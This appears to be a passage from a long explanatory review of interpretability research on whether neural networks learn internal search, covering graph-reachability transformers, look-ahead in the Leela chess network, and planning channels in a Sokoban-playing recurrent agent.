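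The network had learned to work out which points can be reached from each point. Suppose 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5. At one layer, the activations for 1 encode that 3 is reachable, and those for 3 encode that 5 is. The next layer combines them, so the activations for 1 also encode that 5 is reachable. Saparov and colleagues reconstructed these steps by changing individual parts of the computation. They found the procedure on almost all problems in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

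This is strong evidence that training can produce search. The network searches without a proxy, because it calculates reachability exactly, which is feasible on graphs of at most 41 points.

### Fixed depth and separate weights

A transformer has to learn a repeated step separately in each layer that uses it, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. If each step of look-ahead takes two layers, a 12-layer network can look at most six steps ahead.

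Working in parallel relaxes this limit. If a network has recorded everything within four steps of each point, one more layer can join these records and cover eight steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for any k of at least 3, a transformer with k layers can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Three layers give 2 steps, five give 5, and eight give 33. The count includes the move to a neighbouring point, so a five-layer network checks whether the goal is within four steps of each neighbour. It doesn't necessarily find the shortest route.

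Ma and Sojoudi constructed the weights by hand, so the result shows what a network could do with suitable weights. They prove that training can find the weights only for a two-layer network that writes out its search one move at a time, and the proof assumes that the first layer is fixed in advance and the training data is specially designed.

Parallel look-ahead also has to store a record of every point, and it starts from a complete list of connections. A chess network receives one position and would have to generate the later positions itself, and there are far too many to store. Short look-ahead is still possible in chess, but the exponential formula doesn't apply there.

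A network may also be able to carry out a procedure that training fails to find. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent improves the weights in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if most of the algorithm has to be in place before it helps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this with graphs in which several identical branches led out from a centre. The model had to name the first point on the branch that ended at the target, and each training run used branches of only one length. A partly correct procedure didn't help, because every first point looked equally good until the model had traced the whole branch.

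A small transformer trained from scratch learned to do this for branches of three steps but not four, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o managed five after training on such problems. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But some of those trained on five steps could also solve problems of up to eight, so they could carry out longer plans than training could teach them directly. Small transformers have learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when trained on a mix of short and long problems.

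Xu and colleagues call this ability latent planning, but it may not be search. The small transformer's attention was concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre. Only one connection leads into each point on a branch, so a network that works backwards has only one path to follow and could name the right branch without evaluating the others. The experiment is better evidence about how many consecutive steps a model can learn to perform in a forward pass than about whether it compares options.

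Even with mixed training, the chance that a training run succeeded fell almost to zero when Saparov and colleagues kept the network at eight layers and increased the size of the graphs. On graphs of a fixed size, larger networks were no more reliable at finding the solution.

These limits apply to a single forward pass. A recurrent network can store intermediate results and continue from them, and a language model can write down its steps. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the path backwards from the target, it solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates.

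### Whether the question is too confused to pursue

There is also a case for no longer looking for learned search. A definition broad enough to include binary search, gradient descent and trial and error covers almost any process that reaches an answer in stages, so it gives an experimenter nothing definite to look for. A narrow definition may miss the form of search that training produced. A network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate an open-ended search, perhaps with a series of heuristic rules, which makes selection harder to distinguish from control. Even if someone found a search, it might not have a consistent objective.

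These are good reasons not to expect one experiment to settle whether a network searches. But researchers can test for parts of search, such as evaluating or eliminating options, without agreeing on a definition of search. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) does this for networks that solve routing problems. It uses probes to look for a ranking of the available actions inside the network, then intervenes to test whether the network relies on that ranking. It adapts the method from studies of networks that play chess and Sokoban, where the board is fixed, to problems where the number of options changes. The results can provide evidence about the third and fourth conditions of the working test even if nobody knows whether more computing steps would improve the network's choice.

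Negative results remain hard to interpret. NicholasKees and janus point out that an experiment often tests a narrower hypothesis than the one the researcher has in mind. For example, if probes find no candidate moves in a chess network, the network may still be searching by comparing threats instead.

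## Testing a chess network for look-ahead

To look for future moves inside a network, a researcher first needs some idea of where the network would store them. The location is easier to guess in the transformer used by the chess program Leela Chess Zero, because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. Erik Jenner and colleagues used this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to test whether the network looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single forward pass, without Leela's search program.

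### A separate record for each square

The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 100 million parameters. It stores 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Information travels between squares through *attention heads*, 24 in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes an *attention entry*, a number that determines how much information moves from one square to the other. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

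After the last layer, the policy output scores each move using only the numbers for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the *target square*). The value output combines all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy learned to predict the visit counts of a search.

Since a move's final score depends on the squares where it starts and ends, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers would also store information about later moves on those moves' squares.

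### Choosing puzzles that a weaker network fails

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning move and a known best line for both players. Each side's moves are counted separately, so the third move in the line is the player's second. The researchers then ran a chess network much smaller than Leela, with 390,000 parameters, on the same puzzles. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the small network to give the opponent's best reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

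If the small network finds a move, a simple heuristic can probably find it too, and look-ahead would be hard to detect. If Leela misses the solution, we have no reason to expect its activations to represent the solution's later moves. And if the opponent has several reasonable replies, the first move doesn't determine the third, so no probe could predict it reliably.

The filters also limit what the results apply to. Puzzles are already unusual positions, and the filters kept only 2.5% of them, favouring sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17% of the chosen puzzles. A larger network might solve these puzzles with more complicated heuristic rules, so the small network's failure makes look-ahead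 more likely but doesn't prove it.

Activation patching takes activations from a second position. If that position differed from the puzzle in some obvious way, such as a missing queen, patching would mostly reveal how the network registers the pieces on the board. Jenner and colleagues instead generated a few hundred small changes to each position by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept changes that lowered Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but reduced the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. From these they chose the change that affected the small network's output least. The patch therefore carries a difference that strongly affects Leela's output but has little effect on a simpler network's.

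### A rook that has not moved yet

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered position differs on h6, so patching that square has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, it is g6, where the policy output reads part of the knight move's score.

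The same pattern held across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured it in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%. The gap is impressive because the comparison square had the largest effect of 61 squares in each puzzle.

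For the rook on h4 to influence the choice of the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in its attention pattern was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, zeroing the single entry lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must have other routes for the information or other ways of finding the move.

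Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Rook heads could use information on h4 to work out what a rook would attack from there, before any rook arrives. To test this, the researchers cut the attention entries that carry information away from the third move's target square, but only in heads for the type of piece that lands there. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out.

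The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same entries in heads for other pieces, or cutting entries from a random square, had little effect. This is the study's most specific evidence for look-ahead, because the damage depends on which piece will stand on the square two moves later.

Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's target square. It compares the activations h on the first move's target square, t, with those on every other square y, and gives each one the score

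h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c,

where U and V are matrices and c is a constant, all learned in training. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of the puzzles held back for testing. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so it wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. The patching results show that this square also matters to the output.

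A minimax search has to consider the opponent's reply, but patching the target square of that second move had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the square differed from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to group 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In group 11223, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on a second, and the fifth on a third, and patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect. In group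 11233, the player's fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved, and the effect almost disappears. Seven moves seems to be about the limit, since patching the seventh move's square has a small effect and a probe for that square does only slightly better than it does on a random network.

L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move, and responds to similar patterns of squares early and late in a line. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network has learned something more general than a separate rule for each distance. However, L12H12 is more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more important in lines that don't. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, no single head matters much. An ordinary search would treat all these lines the same way, so the differences fit a collection of specialized mechanisms at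 least as well as a single look-ahead procedure. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Probes could also predict the opponent's reply from the activations with high accuracy, although patching the reply's square had little effect. The network therefore has the information a minimax search would need, but nobody has shown how the network uses it.

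Search requires comparing several lines, not just following one. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz looked for positions with exactly two serious candidate moves, A and B. Leela had to give each of these first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in the two lines at least 70%. The player's four moves had to land on different squares, and the correct line couldn't end in checkmate. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all these conditions.

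Patching the target square of B's first move made Leela more likely to play A. This is expected, because the policy output reads B's score from that square and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect, and patching the corresponding square for A had the opposite effect. Information about what follows one candidate can therefore change the probability of playing the other.

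But this doesn't require the network to compare the lines in its middle layers. Suppose moves A and B both have a score of 2 and all other moves are negligible, so A and B each have a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73% even though its own score hasn't changed. A network that scored each line separately and compared the scores only in the output step would therefore produce Cruz's result.

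The attention entries suggest that this is roughly what happens. L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between lines. The exceptions were a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, with two different ways to force checkmate. In those, the head also connected one line's third move to the other's first. The samples are also small, at 36 to 111 puzzles for each of the four groups with reported results.

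*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of separate calculations. Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a newer Leela network. Miłosz and colleagues point out that it is larger than the one in the other studies. Lin and colleagues trained simpler replacements for BT4's layers, with many components but only a few active at a time. By switching components off, they traced which ones contributed to each candidate move and found that the pathways for different moves are largely parallel.

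In one of the researchers' positions, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8% but gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to components that put too much weight on defending White's pawn on g2. An error in scoring one move can therefore put the wrong move first, even if the network has calculated much of what makes the right one good.

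### Reading a policy from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, and looked at which move it would play if it stopped early. To get a policy after layer 8, for example, they set everything that layers 9 to 14 would add to zero, kept the steps that rescale the numbers, and fed the result to the policy output. This adapts a method called the *logit lens*, which researchers first used on language models. They then had the policies play one another in a tournament:

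| Policy read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 over the last three layers. The middle layers may do more than the small rise suggests. Jenner and colleagues found that the third move's square was already critical in layer 10, but the policy output can't use information stored on that square until a later layer moves it to the first move's square. Attention head L12H12 moves some of it in layer 12, where the rating also starts to climb steeply.

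Kendall's τ between a layer's ranking of the moves and the final ranking stays near zero through the middle layers, so the network doesn't settle gradually on its final choice. In one puzzle where a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate, the early layers favour captures. Layer 9 gives 49% probability to a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 gives 52% to a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice gets 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the final output. This progression looks like a series of increasingly sophisticated rules, but the network could be looking ahead at the same time without the policy output showing it yet.

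### Solutions that disappear

In other puzzles, the right move ranks first after one of the earlier layers, but another move later overtakes it. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and found 8,648 of them using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played.

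In one forgotten puzzle, the player can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver checkmate on the next turn. Every other move loses. These are the probabilities of the queen capture:

| Policy read from | Probability of the winning move |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 46% |
| Layer 11 | 60% |
| Layer 12 | 88% |
| Layer 13 | 31% |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 6% |

The full network's first choice is to retreat the queen to c8, at 37%.

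One layer can hardly have computed a forced checkmate, so the 46% after layer 0 probably has a simpler cause. The early layers favor captures, and this move is a capture with check. Among the forgotten solutions, 77.9% are captures and 76.9% are checks, so an early layer could often pick the right move for a similarly simple reason. A puzzle can therefore count as forgotten even if the network never computed the solution.

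Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified that square correctly in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 cut the winning move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. By their criterion, which compares patching the third move's square with patching a random one, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

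They then tested how often the earlier solution depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the single L12H12 entry removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries. Cutting the single entry together with the corresponding entry of a head in layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds, because the same information could take other routes. The results show that look-ahead was necessary for many of the lost solutions, but others may have come from heuristic rules.

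### Steering against safe play

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them. In 63.4% of them, the solution still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, so the network switches to another move only in the second half of that layer, which processes each square separately.

To measure what kinds of moves each layer favours, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, such as king safety and threats. For a term c and a policy π, they computed

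Σ_m π(m) × [c(after m) − c(now)],

which is the average change in c if the policy chooses the move. The earlier layers lean towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then tested whether this shift causes the wrong answers. They calculated the direction in the activations that most strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction on all 64 squares. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

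This is good evidence that a preference for safe play keeps many winning moves out of the final output. It is weaker evidence that steering brings back solutions the network had already worked out, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward attacking play, and 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general push towards attacking moves would by itself recover some of them. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this and found that three of their four safety-related terms steered better than their association with such moves would predict, so that push is probably not the whole explanation.

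When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, its most-visited move was the solution in 99.4% of them. Training would therefore have corrected the network if it had included these positions, so the training objective isn't the cause of the forgetting. The last layer is useful overall. Without it, the network finds the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it normally solves. Forgotten puzzles turned up in every Leela network the researchers examined, but they ran the steering and look-ahead tests on just one.

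### What the value output reveals

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives the player a better chance of winning after the solution than after the move the network actually chooses. This can sound as if the network knows the right move and plays another. But the two figures come from running the network again on two new positions, one after each move. In the puzzle position itself, the value output doesn't show a win either:

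| Puzzles | Winning chance before the move | Winning chance after the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

In the queen puzzle, the network's estimate of the winning chance is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it. A simple program could find the winning move by trying every legal move and running the network on each resulting position. A single forward pass of the network evidently doesn't do the equivalent. If it did, and returned the value of the best move, the average estimate before the move in forgotten puzzles would be at least 75.6%.

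The value output is much closer to the average over all moves, weighted by how likely the policy is to play them:

V(s) ≈ Σ_m π(m) × V(after m).

For the forgotten puzzles, the average winning chance is 21.6% on the left and 23.0% on the right. So the value output estimates how the game will go if the policy chooses the move, including the chance that the policy misses the win. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the solution, which the policy still plays 16.9% of the time on average.

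The network's computation before a move therefore disagrees with its computation after the move. This disagreement shows that the network's evaluations are good enough for a search to find the solution, but that one forward pass often fails to use them to choose the move (language models may also represent values without using them). Leela's search program makes up for this, finding the first move of 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with 8 evaluations, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048.

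### Applying the working test

Leela's network meets the first condition in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. Its activations predict the third move of the best line with 92% accuracy. A chess program would normally find that move by searching. The researchers used only puzzles that the network solves, so the 92% doesn't measure how often it finds the right line in ordinary games.

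It meets the second condition when compared with Leela's own search, because it saves a lot of work, but not necessarily when compared with a fast program looking for a short checkmate. Leela's training search visited a median of 809 positions on the solved puzzles before it stopped, while the network produces its answer in one forward pass. But with 30 moves in each position, there are only 27,000 lines of three moves, which a program that checks a million lines a second could examine in 27 milliseconds.

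The third condition requires the same quantity for at least two alternatives. Cruz's results support this in positions where the network favors two moves about equally, since information about the follow-up to each affects the choice. The parallel pathways in BT4 are also evidence for it. But these experiments only locate information about a later move. They don't show that the network also represents how good the resulting position would be, which an evaluation requires.

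The evidence is weakest for the fourth condition, that the choice depends on comparing the results. The policy output compares the moves' scores, but so does any similar network's. Cruz's patches show that look-ahead contributes to the scores. The forgotten puzzles show that a preference for safe play also contributes, sometimes enough to outweigh a forced checkmate. So the network looks ahead along individual lines, probably for more than one candidate move. But it may compare the candidates only once, at the end, using scores that mix look-ahead with heuristic rules.

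The stronger version of the test also requires that further computing steps improve the choice. The ratings rise from layer to layer, but this could come from better rules instead of better evaluations. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change the expected outcome of one line in a middle layer, leave the other line alone, and check whether the later layers switch to the better one. None of these studies did that, partly because nobody has found where the network stores the expected outcome of a line, if it stores one at all.

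## Reconstructing how a Sokoban agent plans

Researchers have explained more of the computation in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and is much smaller than Leela's. They have located its planned moves, the numbers it uses to choose between them, and many of the weights that produce both.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, and have four boxes and four targets.

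Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by *model-free reinforcement learning*. Training made moves more likely if they led to more reward. The networks were given no model of the game for predicting the results of their moves, and no search program ran alongside them. In the version that later researchers analyzed, the agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

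The design is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. This version has three layers, each with 32 *channels*, which are grids of numbers with one number for each square of the board. When a layer updates a square, it combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The network runs through all its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Activations carry over from one tick to the next and from one move to the next, so the network can repeat a step it has learned. This version has 1.29 million parameters, compared with about 100 million in Leela's network.

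### Giving the agent more time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to compute. Their network solved 99% of new levels at the easiest difficulty, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

To test the effect of extra computing time, they blocked the agent's first few moves, so that the network kept calculating while the board stayed the same. Up to ten of these *thinking steps* raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid structure, did not improve.

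Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. More than 16 steps made the agent slightly worse. It solved some levels only with the extra thinking time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, collected the reward for that box and then couldn't finish the level.

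The agent also takes extra time when nobody blocks its moves. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 a step. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that it does this on harder levels and that most loops begin within the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks replaced much of their pacing with standing still, and the total time they spent on the two stayed about the same. So most of the loops probably give the agent time to compute.

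None of this shows what the network does with the time. In the discussion under *Pacing Outside the Box*, a reader pointed out that it might be extracting more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence would, instead of looking ahead. A computation can give better answers with more time without searching, as when calculating a square root by successive approximation.

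Comparing the agent with a known search algorithm is also inconclusive. If the network searched as A* does, it should need the most thinking steps on the levels where A* expands the most states. Taufeeque and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two. But their A* used the sum of the Manhattan distances from each box to its nearest target as its heuristic, and different levels would be hard for a search with a different heuristic.

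### Probe, watch, then alter

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They tested a DRC in three steps, which other researchers can adapt to other agents:

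1. Decide what a plan in this environment would have to contain, and train probes to find it in the activations.
2. Decode the plan at every tick, and watch how it forms and whether it changes when it runs into trouble.
3. Alter the plan inside the network, and check whether the agent carries out the altered version.

For the first step, the researchers gave every square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after it had finished the level.

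The probe for a square read only the 32 activations that one layer stores for that square. With five possible answers it had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a Sokoban solution on its own. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. They then let both probes also see the eight neighbouring squares. This helped the raw-board probe a lot but hardly helped the activation probe, so the network seems to store each planned move on the square where it will happen. Bush and colleagues measured performance with the macro F1 score, which gives the five answers equal weight, because the right answer for most squares is "never" and a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy.

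In the second step, they drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board. Paths of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first followed a blocked route and then switched to a longer, open one. Five thinking steps gave the network 15 extra ticks, during which the decoded plans more accurately predicted what the agent later did.

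The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues connects this to the pacing. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 points a step during loops and 0.60 outside them.

The arrows are good evidence that the network forms plans, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. When an arrow changes direction, the network may have rejected a bad route, or a better rule may have replaced an arrow that a crude rule produced.

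For the third step, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. There were 200 in which the agent had to choose a route for itself, and 200 in which it had to choose one for a box. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size:

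| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sent the agent the long way surprisingly often, so the 56.2% in the first layer is less impressive than it would look without that baseline. The result for boxes is clearest in the third layer, at 80.6% against a baseline of 4.1%.

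These were simple levels made for the purpose. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar interventions at 24,000 points in standard hard levels. Intervening with their probe for box directions changed the next push as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. The rate for the agent's own movements was only 20.7%, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box pushes, with the agent's walking following from them.

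Bush and colleagues also examined the network at 50 points early in training. The better their probes could decode the plan, the more extra levels the network solved when it was given time to think. This correlation is expected if thinking time works by improving the plan, but it is weaker evidence than the interventions because almost everything about a network improves early in training.

AI research agents have found it easier to locate the network's plan than to explain it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents the trained network and asked them whether it plans, without showing them the original paper's results. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They did best on probing and worse on interventions, and they missed that paths grow from both ends.

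### Following a path through the weights

Probes show what a network stores but not how it computes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each of the DRC's 96 channels and then the weights that connect them. They found that 59 channels, which they called *path channels*, store planned movements. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it to the right. You can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

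Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the earlier push is over.

The network builds a path by extending it. Its first layers mark the squares next to boxes and targets as possible beginnings and ends. Certain weights then copy an activation from one square to the next in the direction of the push, and others copy it backwards. This is a simplified picture of a straight corridor with the box on the leftmost square and the target at T:

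```
start        →  .  .  .  .  .  →  T
1 update     →  →  .  .  .  →  →  T
2 updates    →  →  →  .  →  →  →  T
3 updates    →  →  →  →  →  →  →  T
```

These weights function as a model of the game because they encode where a box ends up after a push. Other weights let a path turn, but they are much smaller than the weights for continuing straight.

A 20-by-20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues designed shows what happens when a path goes wrong. One path grows forward from the box and another grows backward from the target. The backward path reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. Both options become active, but the straight one is stronger because its weights are larger.

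Activations for different directions on the same square inhibit each other, so the stronger one soon suppresses the other. Suppose two directions have strengths a and b, and each update replaces a with 1.4a − 0.6b and b with 1.4b − 0.6a. Strengths of 0.50 and 0.45 become 0.43 and 0.33, then 0.40 and 0.20, then 0.44 and 0.04. The gap doubles with each update, so even a small initial difference soon becomes large. The real network's arithmetic is more complicated, but it has the same effect.

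In this level, going straight on fails because the path hits a wall, turns, and hits another wall. Wall squares produce strong negative activations, and the weights that extend paths spread negative values just as they spread positive ones. The negative values therefore travel back along the path and weaken it as far as the junction. The other direction at the junction is then no longer suppressed, and a new path grows that way and meets the one coming from the box.

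Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by making the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then failed to backtrack and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when a path collapsed next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where inhibition between directions also produces negative values.

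They tested the inhibition in a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Normally one route disappears within a couple of moves. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

### How much the account explains

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced channels' activations with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from a blank state. This removes anything the channels had built up over earlier moves. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference could come from the size of the groups, so they also tested 37 randomly chosen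 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

They then compared the channels with the earlier probes as a means of changing the agent's next move. A success here means that the agent took any one of the alternative moves they tried to induce:

| What the researchers altered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels holding the next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels holding the next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
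| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The first two rows are weak evidence about planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The channels work much better than the probe for the agent's movement, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. For box movement, the channels' advantage is under four points and the margins of error overlap, so the probe already captured most of what matters.

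A better test of the explanation is whether it can account for a failure and suggest a repair. The network's last layers fit only a 10-by-10 board, so for larger boards the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads off the next move. The network could then solve the level with the misleading junction at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It also failed on simple zigzag corridors from 16 by 16 upwards, however much time it had to compute.

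This happens because activations in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. On the 40-by-40 board, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 90% of the previous strength, for example, 35% would be left after ten squares and 4% after thirty. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update the hidden state, including the path channels, by 1.2. The network then solved the 40-by-40 level, and zigzags up to 25 by 25, without retraining.

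In the example, a factor of 1.2 would turn 90% into 108%, so the path would no longer fade, but wrong paths would persist too. When the researchers used a factor of 1.4, the 40-by-40 plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack. They had also tried scaling other sets of weights, with less success, so they knew from the account what was wrong but not exactly which weights to change.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and extension weights, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition. The account still leaves 21 channels unlabelled and doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. A DRC updates every square from its neighbours using the same weights. This suits a method that extends paths one square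 at a time, so the network's design may have favoured this solution.

### Activation strength as a proxy for value

The number in a path channel records a planned push, and its size determines whether the push stays in the plan. Targets raise the number, walls lower it, and both effects spread along the path. When two directions compete on a square, the network keeps the one with the higher number. In a talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues call these numbers "sort of a value function" for actions.

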